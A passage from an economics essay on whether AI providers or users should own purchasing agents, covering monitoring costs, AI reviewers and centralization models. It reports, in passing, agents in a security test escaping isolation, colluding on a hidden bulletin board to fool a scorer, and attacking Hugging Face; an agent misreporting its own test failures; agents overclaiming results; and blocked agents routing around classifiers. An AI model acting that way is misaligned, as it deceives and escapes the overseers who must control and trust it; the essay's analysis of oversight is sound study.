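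The other big difference is that a provider can watch many copies of an agent at once, whereas each truck needed its own trip recorder. Suppose an update causes a serious mistake in one order out of 2,000. The furniture maker, with 100 orders a month, would see the mistake about once every 20 months and might put it down to bad luck. A provider with 5,000 such customers would see about 250 cases in the first month.

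Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh point out that such errors don't average out across firms as independent human errors would. They compare this to the 2010 stock market crash, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading. If thousands of purchasing agents misread the same new price quote format on the same morning, someone who can see all of them has a much better chance of stopping them in time.

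The provider's ability to compare logs from many agents may be the best argument for having it operate them that has no parallel in trucking. But the logs can be combined without common ownership of the agents. A furniture maker could own its agent and send the records to a shared monitoring service, though it may not want to reveal what it pays for timber. The provider would also miss some outcomes. It can see that 5,000 agents ordered varnish, but not that the varnish peeled off the chairs, unless its customers report it.

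Running all the copies doesn't guarantee control over them either. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a security test escaped an environment with no internet access and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Someone watching each agent separately might have missed this, because the agents were working together.

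## What it costs to monitor an AI agent

In the first monitoring example, provider ownership was better only if the tool cost less than 6. Monitoring an AI agent has no single price, because it can mean four things: keeping logs, screening the work with small classifiers, having another AI model review it, and having people check it. Logs cost almost nothing, while human checking can cost more than the agent itself.

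### Keeping logs

Agent software can record every instruction, model response, command and result. Suppose the furniture maker's agent handles 100 orders a month and records 60,000 tokens for each. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. At about four characters per token, a month of records takes up about 24 megabytes, which costs well under a cent to store.

A log only helps detect problems if someone reads it. If the provider keeps the log, the furniture maker also has to trust that nobody has edited it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) suggests tamper-evident logs and digital signatures that show which version of the model ran, which tools it used and who gave permission. These would make it cheaper to check how the agent did its work, but a purchase can still be bad even if the log of it is authentic.

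### Screening with small classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic built classifiers to stop its models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early version added 23 percent to the computing needed to run the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this added computing was reduced.

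They first introduced a classifier that read each answer together with the question. Screening cost about 50 percent more, but testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. They then split the job into two stages. A small classifier reads everything and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one that costs three times as much to run. If the small one costs 1 per conversation, screening 100 conversations costs 100 + 10 × 3 = 130, compared with 300 for sending them all to the larger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-stage design to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images.

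The biggest reduction in computing came from linear probes. A probe is a simple formula that uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes to estimate whether the text is harmful, so it needs hardly any extra computing. With a probe as the first stage, the whole system used less than a fortieth of the computing used by the single classifier that read questions and answers together. Starting from the early version's 23 percent, that gives 23 × 1.5 ÷ 40, or a little under 1 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the versions protected different models.

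The cheaper system also performed better. It flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the early version. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one trick that got fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because nobody else has access to its internal activations. A furniture maker that runs an open-weight model could use one if it could train the probe or get it from somebody else. But these classifiers are trained to detect dangerous conversations, and would not flag an agent that had paid too much for varnish.

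Other classifiers check what an agent is about to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that examines each command from a coding agent and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per command, and Anthropic has stopped charging most subscribers for them. In a test with deliberately malicious commands, it missed 12 percent before Anthropic improved it and 7 percent afterward.

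False alarms also take up staff time, which doesn't appear on the token bill. Backslash Security, a security vendor, cites an earlier Anthropic test in which the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of legitimate actions. If the purchasing agent took 4,000 actions a month, that rate would produce 16 false alarms. At five minutes each, they would take 80 minutes of the bookkeeper's time. The actual time would probably be lower, since a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed without asking anyone.

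### Review by another model

A reviewing model can read the whole record of a job and judge whether the agent did what the user wanted. OpenAI does this with its staff's coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model reads each session after it ends, including the agent's internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. In five months, it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and sent about 1,000 moderate alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. It also flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, but nobody knows how many problems both the employees and the monitor missed. Because the review happens after the session, it also can't stop a bad order from going out.

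More thorough reviews cost much more. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service in which a team of agents looks for bugs in a proposed change to a program, tries to rule out false alarms and ranks the remaining findings by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, and a person still has to approve each change. At Anthropic, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. Engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, though that figure doesn't measure how many bugs the agents missed.

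### Verification by people

The furniture maker's staff can count the boxes on a pallet in a minute or two. They need longer to find out whether a better supplier was available, and may need years to learn whether the varnish lasts. Ordinary software can do some of the checks, such as comparing an invoice with a quote, but people have to do much of the rest.

People can be careless checkers, though. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests for permission. Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

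Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than they would with their own files. Clicking through requests all day is also very different from spending 15 minutes on one order. Still, the study shows that having a person approve every step can take a lot of time and catch very little. Anthropic does recommend that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

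### One month's bill

The furniture maker can estimate what each kind of checking would cost. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. Suppose the agent writes 20,000 tokens for each order and reads 500,000, because the software sends it the record so far at every step. Running the agent then costs $4.00 + $0.80 = $4.80 per order.

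A reviewing model at the same prices reads the finished 60,000-token record once and writes a 2,000-token report, which costs $0.48 + $0.08 = $0.56. The bookkeeper costs the firm $40 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check an order properly.

| Activity | Orders | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does the purchasing | 100 | $480 |
| Reviewing model reads everything | 100 | $56 |
| Reviewing model reads a tenth | 10 | $5.60 |
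| Bookkeeper checks for one hour | 4 | $40 |
| Bookkeeper checks everything | 100 | $1,000 |

The reviewing model could read 71 orders for the price of one hour of the bookkeeper's time. Reading everything adds about 12 percent to the agent's bill. That percentage would be higher if the provider discounted text the model had already read, because the discount would lower the agent's bill but hardly affect the reviewer's.

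AI review can cost more than human review. If each order needed a $20 review like those Anthropic sells for code, 100 reviews would cost $2,000, twice as much as the bookkeeper.

The bookkeeper could also check only a tenth of the orders, for $100 a month. If the agent gets 4 percent of orders wrong, a month's ten random checks have about a 34 percent chance of including at least one bad order, and six months of checks have about a 91 percent chance. Sampling is a reasonable way to find errors the agent makes repeatedly, but it has a 90 percent chance of missing a one-time order for ten times too much timber.

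A sensible compromise is for the reviewing model to read everything and the bookkeeper to check whatever it flags. If it flags eight orders, the firm pays $56 + $80 = $136. The bookkeeper would still miss any bad order that the reviewing model passed.

### Falling prices and growing workloads

How fast the $56 falls depends on the kind of reviewer the furniture maker needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year up to early 2025. For other levels of performance, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of about 5 to 10 a year.

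Prices for a given class of models fall more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones (a drop of about 36 percent a year). The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts a similar decline in providers' costs, with a trillion-parameter model costing over 90 percent less to run in 2030 than in 2025, or about 37 percent less each year.

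Monitoring costs fall more slowly when the reviewer has to keep up with the agent. If today's reviewer is good enough, the furniture maker can switch to cheaper models that match it. With prices falling tenfold per year, the $56 cost of review would fall to 56 cents in two years. But the agent may improve and make mistakes that today's reviewer can't detect. If the firm has to keep upgrading the reviewer and prices fall at Du's mid-tier rate, the review would still cost about $23 in two years.

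Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the bookkeeper's $80. If token prices fell by 90 percent, the combined bill would fall by only 37 percent, from $136 to $85.60.

The total can rise even as each check gets cheaper, because agents do more work each year. Code output per engineer at Anthropic rose 200 percent in a year, and human review became a bottleneck. Suppose the furniture maker's agent also starts handling invoices and customer quotes, and so does 300 jobs a month instead of 100. Suppose too that token prices halve and the reviewing model still flags 8 percent of jobs. AI review then costs $84 a month and the bookkeeper's checks cost $240. The cost per job falls from $1.36 to $1.08, but the monthly bill rises from $136 to $324.

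The cost of monitoring each job matters more than the total cost in deciding who should own an agent. A higher total is no reason to change owners if the extra work is worth more than the extra checking costs. But the bookkeeper's hours are limited, and a firm that runs out of them may stop checking.

### Why human checking may fall behind

Catalini and colleagues argue that this will happen throughout the economy. They compare two costs for every task, which in simplified form are:

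cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = checker's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ checker's experience

Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automation and leaves the cost of verification unchanged. More knowledge, including a company's private data, also makes automation cheaper. Verification gets cheaper if mistakes show up sooner. A more experienced checker works faster but also charges more. Someone with twice the bookkeeper's experience could check an order in half the time, which would cost $7.50 instead of $10 if they charged $60 an hour, but $12.50 if they charged $100.

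A firm automates a task when an agent can do it for less than a person. It can afford to verify the work when checking costs less than the most it will pay for safety. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that firms can afford to automate minus the share they can afford to verify. Suppose an agent could do 70 of the furniture maker's 100 kinds of office task more cheaply than its staff, and the firm could afford to check 40 of those. The gap is 30 percentage points. If computing gets cheaper and the agent can do 90 more cheaply than staff, but the firm can still afford to check only 40, the gap grows to 50 points.

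Competition pushes firms to automate those other tasks anyway, since the firm keeps the savings while other people may bear part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues also think that the supply of good checkers will shrink. A trainee who never compares quotes won't learn what a suspicious one looks like, and experienced people who correct an agent produce training data that helps replace them.

Catalini and colleagues' model usefully separates the cost of doing work from the cost of checking it, but they don't fit it to data. The gap between the two costs widens largely because the formula for doing work includes computing power and the formula for checking it doesn't. The model also allows for better tools that reveal mistakes sooner or help people check faster, so which cost falls faster is an open question. As evidence of growing capabilities, the paper notes that coding tools' accuracy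 on one benchmark rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent in a year, according to Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, but this is evidence about automation and doesn't show whether verification costs changed.

The formula may also overstate the cost of checking work whose results take years to appear. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost because the checker is responsible for the result throughout. That makes sense for an engineer who signs off on a bridge, but the furniture maker might only need to spend ten minutes checking the varnish's test certificate, even if peeling would take two years to show.

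The gap hardly matters for tasks where people can check an answer without understanding how the AI found it. Catalini and colleagues give protein folding and mathematical proofs as examples. Most of the furniture maker's orders are easy to check in the same way, but the choice of a sawmill for a five-year contract is not.

### Can AI reviewers close the gap?

If an AI can do the checking, the second cost also falls as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues add this to the model by letting firms use the cheaper of a human or an AI checker. The gap then closes in the model, but they warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent.

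Suppose the agent gets 4 of its 100 orders wrong each month. A reviewer that misses 10 percent of errors at random lets through 0.4 bad orders on average. Suppose instead that the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstanding of timber prices, which causes half of the errors. It misses both of those and 10 percent of the other two, so an average of 2.2 bad orders get through. The furniture maker would see the same number of completed reviews in both cases and might believe it was equally safe. Catalini and colleagues assume shared errors have a large effect but don't measure it.

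There is some evidence that models are poor judges of their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and communications work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a furniture maker asked its agent to choose between the agent's purchasing plan and the bookkeeper's, it could easily end up with the worse plan.

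More capable models may still be biased toward their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased, and were sometimes more biased.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a mistake in an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer that checked only whether the report matched the results would have found nothing wrong.

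An agent's own account of its work can't replace monitoring either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The best agents achieved at most 15 percent of the gains from the human researchers' method, but according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

AI reviewers do better in other settings. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper about feedback on unpublished research papers. Both an AI judge and former journal editors usually preferred AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts. The AI judge might have favored AI writing, but that wouldn't explain the editors' choice. However, a review can give useful feedback and still miss serious errors.

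Models seem to do well at spotting clear violations, such as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and at commenting on other people's work. They seem less reliable at judging whether their own work is good enough, which may explain the mixed results. If so, the furniture maker could rely on an AI reviewer to catch orders above the spending limit, but should have the bookkeeper check the choice of sawmill. It could also use a reviewer from a different company than the agent's, which would help with a model's preference for its own output, though models trained on similar text may still share some errors.

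### What each party can see

Whether any of this favors provider ownership depends on who can do the monitoring. In a provider-operated deployment, access looks roughly like this:

| Information | Provider | User | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and results | Yes | Yes, in the log | If someone shares the log |
| Model's full reasoning | Yes | If the provider shows it | If the provider shows it |
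| Numbers inside the model | Yes | No | Only with special access |
| Other customers' sessions | Yes, where contracts allow | No | If enough customers take part |
| Quality of the goods | If the user reports it | Yes | By inspecting them |

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A provider that hides the full reasoning from customers therefore has an advantage over them and any auditor they hire in detecting misconduct.

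If the furniture maker ran an open-weight model itself, it would have access to the model's reasoning and internal numbers, and the provider would not. Whoever runs the model has this advantage, even if someone else made it. But a provider is much more likely to have the staff to build probes.

A user or an auditor may still be better placed than the provider to choose an independent reviewer. The furniture maker can send its log to a model from one of the provider's competitors for the same $56 a month. The provider has little reason to pay a competitor to look for its mistakes, and may not want to tell customers what the competitor finds.

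### The advantage of size

A large provider can spread some monitoring costs over many customers. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 1,700 hours that people spent testing Anthropic's classifiers would cost $85,000, or $17 per customer for a provider with 5,000 customers. If the furniture maker paid for the same testing alone, it would spend almost 15 times its agent's annual token bill.

Human checking has similar economies of scale, because the number of checks needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on the number of orders. To estimate an error rate of about 4 percent, give or take 1.2 points, someone has to check about 1,000 random orders. That costs $10,000 at the bookkeeper's rate. If the provider's 5,000 customers each place 100 orders a month, the cost spread over one month's orders is 2 cents per order. The furniture maker would have to check every order for ten months, at $10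 each, to learn as much about its own agent.

However, the provider's estimate is an average over all customers. If the agent makes most of its mistakes with timber sold by the bundle, a provider whose customers mostly buy office supplies might report a low error rate that is no use to a furniture maker.

Users who own their agents can also share some of these costs. A trade association or security company could test a popular open-weight model once and sell the results to everyone who runs it. Catalini and colleagues argue that open weights make verification cheaper because outside researchers can test a developer's safety claims and share their tools. They acknowledge that open weights may also make the worst misuse more likely, and that the net effect is an empirical question. The savings from sharing are greatest when everyone runs the same version. A furniture maker that has retrained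 its copy to understand its timber orders can't be sure the shared results still apply, and would have to pay to repeat at least some of the tests.

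## Whether central knowledge favors central control

The furniture maker's staff know that one sawmill tends to deliver wet timber in November. Once they type this into their agent's instructions, a provider that stores the instructions could use it too, even if the staff use the agent perfectly and there is no carelessness to detect. This is a separate argument for central ownership. Monitoring helped trucking companies by revealing how drivers behaved, but AI may also help a central owner by collecting what people know, much as location reports helped dispatchers find the next load.

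In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to this argument if AI can collect such knowledge and process it in one place. They assume "transformative" AI, a possible future technology that can do all the cognitive work people do.

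### Two cafés and a headquarters

Their model has two local managers and a headquarters, which could be the central office of a café chain. All three can make investments that no contract can specify, such as a manager's effort to learn local tastes. As in Grossman and Hart's model, ownership matters because it changes what each party could earn without a deal.

With three parties, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time in random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds. Three parties can arrive in six orders. In three of them, a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what he or she could earn alone, because the model doesn't let the managers team up without headquarters. In one order, the manager arrives just after headquarters, and in the other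 two, the manager arrives last. So for each manager:

return on effort = ½ × (what it adds alone) + ⅙ × (what it adds with headquarters) + ⅓ × (what it adds with everyone)

The last part is the same whoever owns the cafés, so only the first two matter for choosing an owner. Suppose a manager's extra effort adds €12 with the café but no help from headquarters, and €60 if the manager and headquarters work together. A manager who owns the café gets ½ × 12 + ⅙ × 60 = €16 from these two parts. If headquarters owns the café, the manager can earn nothing alone, so the first part disappears.

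The rest depends on whether knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, owning the second café doesn't help headquarters when it deals with the first manager, because only the second manager knows how to run that café. The first manager's return is then ⅙ × 60 = €10. Headquarters has the same incentive to invest under either arrangement, so local ownership is better, which is a mathematical version of Hayek's argument.

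If headquarters has both the knowledge and the cafés, it can coordinate them, for example by moving pastries from a quiet café to a busy one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the resulting gain λ. If λ is 2, the manager's effort adds twice as much when headquarters directs both cafés.

| Owner of the cafés | Manager's return if knowledge can't move | Manager's return if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | €16 | €16 |
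| Headquarters | €10 | €10 × λ |

Central ownership therefore gives managers more reason to invest if λ is above 1.6. The general condition is:

λ > 1 + 3α

Here α is the share of the value that a manager can achieve alone. In the example it is 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2, which gives 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.

When λ is above the threshold, central ownership encourages everyone to invest more, so it must be better. Below the threshold, central ownership may lead managers to invest less, but headquarters still invests more because it could run the cafés without them. If headquarters' work is valuable enough, central ownership can still be better, even when λ is only 1.3.

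In the formal model, all three parties cooperate whether or not ownership is central, and central ownership does better only by making their efforts yield more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also make a more practical argument, that a center reduces the number of connections. Ten cafés need ten links to headquarters, compared with 90 among themselves if each direction counts separately.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's slides for a September 2025 workshop include a simpler version with one entrepreneur and one headquarters. In that version, once knowledge can be transferred, either side may be the better owner, depending on whose investment matters more. So transferable knowledge removes an obstacle to central ownership, but the main reason to prefer central ownership is to coordinate several units.

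### How much headquarters can handle

Even if every manager's knowledge reached headquarters, the people there might not be able to use it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second. They extend the model to N local units, of which headquarters can process only K. If the units are alike, central ownership is better whenever:

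λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With ten units and α = 0.2, the part in the second pair of brackets is about 1.24. If headquarters can process five units, the threshold is twice that, or about 2.49. The threshold falls to about 1.56 with eight units and 1.24 with all ten. So if coordination raises the value of effort by 60 percent, the condition holds only if headquarters can process at least eight units. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary.

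AI raises K because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up more in a database. Much of the fall in the threshold, however, comes from the strict assumption that managers of units headquarters owns but can't process get nothing from working with headquarters alone. If those units kept their ordinary value but gained nothing from coordination, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 1.49 for five units instead of 2.49.

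The formula also compares only two extremes, in which headquarters owns everything or nothing. A chain that can handle five cafés could own those five and leave the rest to their managers. The slides describe a more gradual process, in which more knowledge moves to the center as capacity grows.

### Evidence mostly from before modern AI

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest examples come from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each store should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Across industries, companies that invested more in information technology also grew larger,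 mostly in sales rather than staff.

These cases support the idea that information technology can move decisions to the center, but they are much weaker evidence about AI or ownership. A retailer can grow because it buys more cheaply, even if its store managers know as much as before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also count franchising as a centralized business model, although franchisees often own the businesses they run.

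The one AI system discussed in this evidence is a Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which the shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI "CEO". Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

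Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of the CEO, and that making the shopkeeper follow procedures helped more. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. The experiment was playful, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used, but it illustrates a condition of the theory. A central decision-maker is useful if it knows or can process something that the local one can't, and a second copy of the same model may have no such advantage.

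AI agents have since begun running larger shops. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one that chooses the products and sets the prices at a San Francisco boutique. Even if such shops do well, that won't settle who should own the agent, since an independent shopkeeper or a national chain could use the same software.

### Delay, rare cases and law

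Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name delay as one of several limits to their argument. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program may lose money if its orders travel too far. Timber orders are rarely that urgent, so delay gives the furniture maker little reason to keep its agent on its own machine.

Rare cases matter more to a small firm. AI learns common patterns from large amounts of data but may have seen few examples of an unusual one. A customer might want a table made from a walnut tree that fell in the garden, and the furniture maker would know better than a distant provider which sawmill would cut a single trunk. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink as AI gets better at learning from a few examples. In their slides, they reply that the objection "fights the premise of the workshop", which was about transformative AI. That is a fair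 reply at such a workshop, but a firm choosing an agent now has to judge how well the agent handles the firm's unusual orders.

The law may also keep knowledge or decisions local. Privacy rules can prevent a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. Rules that let customers take their data elsewhere can help smaller competitors. Finally, contracts between AI agents will still have gaps, so a local agent may need the right to decide what to do when something unexpected happens.

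### Knowledge can move outward too

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that much hard-to-explain knowledge is held at headquarters rather than in the branches. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise chain's central office knows about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a written manual. If AI made a restaurant owner as good as the central office at forecasting demand and planning stock, the owner might no longer need the chain.

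Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen. They answer that central ownership will still be better where coordination gains are large and managers achieve little alone. But AI also changes how much managers achieve alone. If it raised α from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold in the two-café model would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. I think this is the central disagreement, because AI can increase both λ and α, and the theory doesn't predict which will grow faster.

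In their slides, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also answer that a single AI agent often does better than a complicated team of agents. That is a reason to use one agent for a task, but a café manager could own that agent as easily as headquarters could.

Earlier technologies moved decisions both toward headquarters and away from it. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) studied American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more freedom to invest, hire and introduce products where software gave them easy access to the company's data, and less where an internal network eased communication with headquarters. An increase of about 20 percentage points in the use of either technology was associated with a change in autonomy of about 0.04 standard deviations, up for the data software and down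 for the network.

Bloom and colleagues found further support for a causal effect by comparing firms at different distances from the German town where the leading maker of the data software began. They measured who made decisions within companies, not who owned the assets. Still, an AI agent combines both technologies. It can give the furniture maker's bookkeeper expert advice on timber contracts and pass what the bookkeeper knows to whoever keeps the records.

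Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and the internet did, leaving large companies with no lasting advantage. Recent data fit this prediction better than they fit a steady move toward concentration. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) uses job advertisements to estimate how fast American industries adopted AI. From 2010 to 2018, a one-standard-deviation increase in adoption was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the leading firm's share of sales among listed companies. From 2019 to 2025, the figure was 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

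In Firooz and colleagues' model, large firms adopt AI first because they can more easily afford the fixed cost, and they take sales from smaller rivals. Concentration starts to fall once about 15 percent of firms use AI, because smaller firms then catch up. Firooz and colleagues put current American adoption at about 18 percent, which would mean concentration has already peaked. But the 15 percent threshold comes from a model fitted to data, and the weaker link between AI adoption and concentration since 2019 doesn't by itself show that concentration is falling.

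Research on new businesses also supports Goldfarb's side. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose 20 percent in American industries with high exposure to generative AI, relative to less exposed ones. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a surge of new firms in parts of China with more AI expertise, and small firms accounted for all of it. *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examined over 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website that ranks new products. Many more people launched products alone after ChatGPT appeared, but teams continued to dominate the top ranks.

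These studies measure who owns businesses but not who owns the AI. A one-person company can be independent of large employers and still rent its only agent from one of a few providers. AI could therefore spread business ownership more widely while concentrating control of the agents.

### When headquarters is an AI provider

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't apply their model to an AI provider and its customers. Several things change if the provider takes the role of headquarters and the furniture maker takes the role of a local manager.

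The gain from coordination is probably much smaller. Two cafés in a chain can share staff and stock, but a furniture maker and a dental practice that rent agents from the same provider have little to coordinate. If λ is 1, provider ownership reduces the furniture maker's return in the example from €16 to €10. It also doesn't give the provider much more reason to invest. Headquarters could run a café without its manager, but if the furniture maker leaves, its purchasing agent earns the provider nothing because nobody needs the timber. In this case, user ownership does better in the model even if all the furniture maker's knowledge can move.

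Some customers can gain from coordination. If 50 of them buy from the same sawmill, the provider can learn from the first delivery of wet timber and warn the other 49. It could also combine their orders to fill a truck. But as with shared monitoring, the provider may not need to own the agents to coordinate them. Goldfarb gives the example of Shopify, which supplies online shops with payment and logistics tools but leaves business decisions to their owners. An AI provider could similarly send the timber warning to agents it doesn't control.

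The gains may be largest inside the furniture maker's own business. Its purchasing agent should use the production schedule, and its invoicing agent should use records of what has arrived. This favors putting all three jobs under common control, but not necessarily the provider's. The furniture maker's own office could coordinate the three agents, as could a provider that runs them all.

The furniture maker's α depends on what it could do without the provider. If it had no usable model of its own, α would be close to zero, and even a small gain from coordination would satisfy the condition for provider ownership. If a good open-weight model let it achieve 80 percent as much alone, the threshold would be 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. Publishing a model's weights moves knowledge from headquarters to users, which strengthens the case for user ownership even for customers who continue to rent.

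The café model leaves out copying, which can protect the furniture maker's investment even when the provider owns the agent. Suppose a copy of the agent's notes makes the furniture maker's extra effort worth €6 without the provider. Half of that counts toward the furniture maker's return, raising it from 10λ to 10λ + 3. This exceeds the €16 from user ownership if λ is above 1.3, compared with 1.6 without the copy.

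Greater processing capacity may matter less here than in the café model. The provider can process records from thousands of customers, but the furniture maker mainly needs to process its own, which AI also makes easier. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that every unit gains equally from coordinating with any other, which they call "quite strong". This assumption is much less plausible for thousands of unrelated customers than for ten cafés.

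People also have to be willing to share what they know. A café chain can require its managers to use the central system, but a furniture maker may leave its best sawmill out of the notes if it thinks the provider will recommend the same sawmill to competitors. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge within organizations, offers a hypothesis for later testing that people may be discouraged from contributing to a central store where everything they add is visible. Employees worried about their managers may also behave differently from customers worried about their rivals.

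AI might also reduce the supply of new knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people who add a little to what everyone knows when they work to understand their own situation. Good advice from an agent about that situation reduces their need to do this work, so they do less of it and shared knowledge grows more slowly. The furniture maker's staff learned about the wet timber by dealing with the sawmill themselves. If the agent takes over those dealings, they may learn less about the next bad supplier and have less to pass on to the provider.

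## What users risk when the provider keeps control

In the earlier monitoring example, if monitoring were free, provider ownership would cost 2 and user ownership would cost 8. The furniture maker should then own its agent only if provider control causes other losses worth more than 6. The losses might be that large, because the provider could withdraw the agent or change its terms, run it in someone else's interest, learn the firm's secrets from the logs, or fail every customer on the same day. Monitoring users more closely doesn't prevent any of these problems, and it makes users' secrets easier to learn.

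### Losing access

Hold-up, described earlier, causes losses before any price increase, because firms that expect one don't tailor their agents. But when a provider withdraws a model, both sides immediately lose the value of the service.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they worked for Anthropic. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. That evening, the blogger Willison (2026) ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a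 minute. The script got a reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error message at 9:59 recommending Opus 4.8, an older model.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 through no fault of their own. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, but with a stricter classifier that made the model refuse more harmless coding requests than before.

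*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the order unprecedented because it covered access to the models as well as the models themselves. A firm running an open-weight model on its own machine would have kept working through those weeks. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

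The episode shows that access can end within hours, but it is weaker evidence of how much users lose when that happens. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms can have built much around it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. It was also not a case of hold-up, since Anthropic gained nothing from the withdrawal. The lasting harm may be that customers become more cautious. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes an unnamed industry source who expected customers abroad to find it harder to commit to American AI. The furniture maker, which keeps its accounts in euros, could be one of them. If it expects another such order, it has less reason to spend €10,000 on tailoring a rented American agent.

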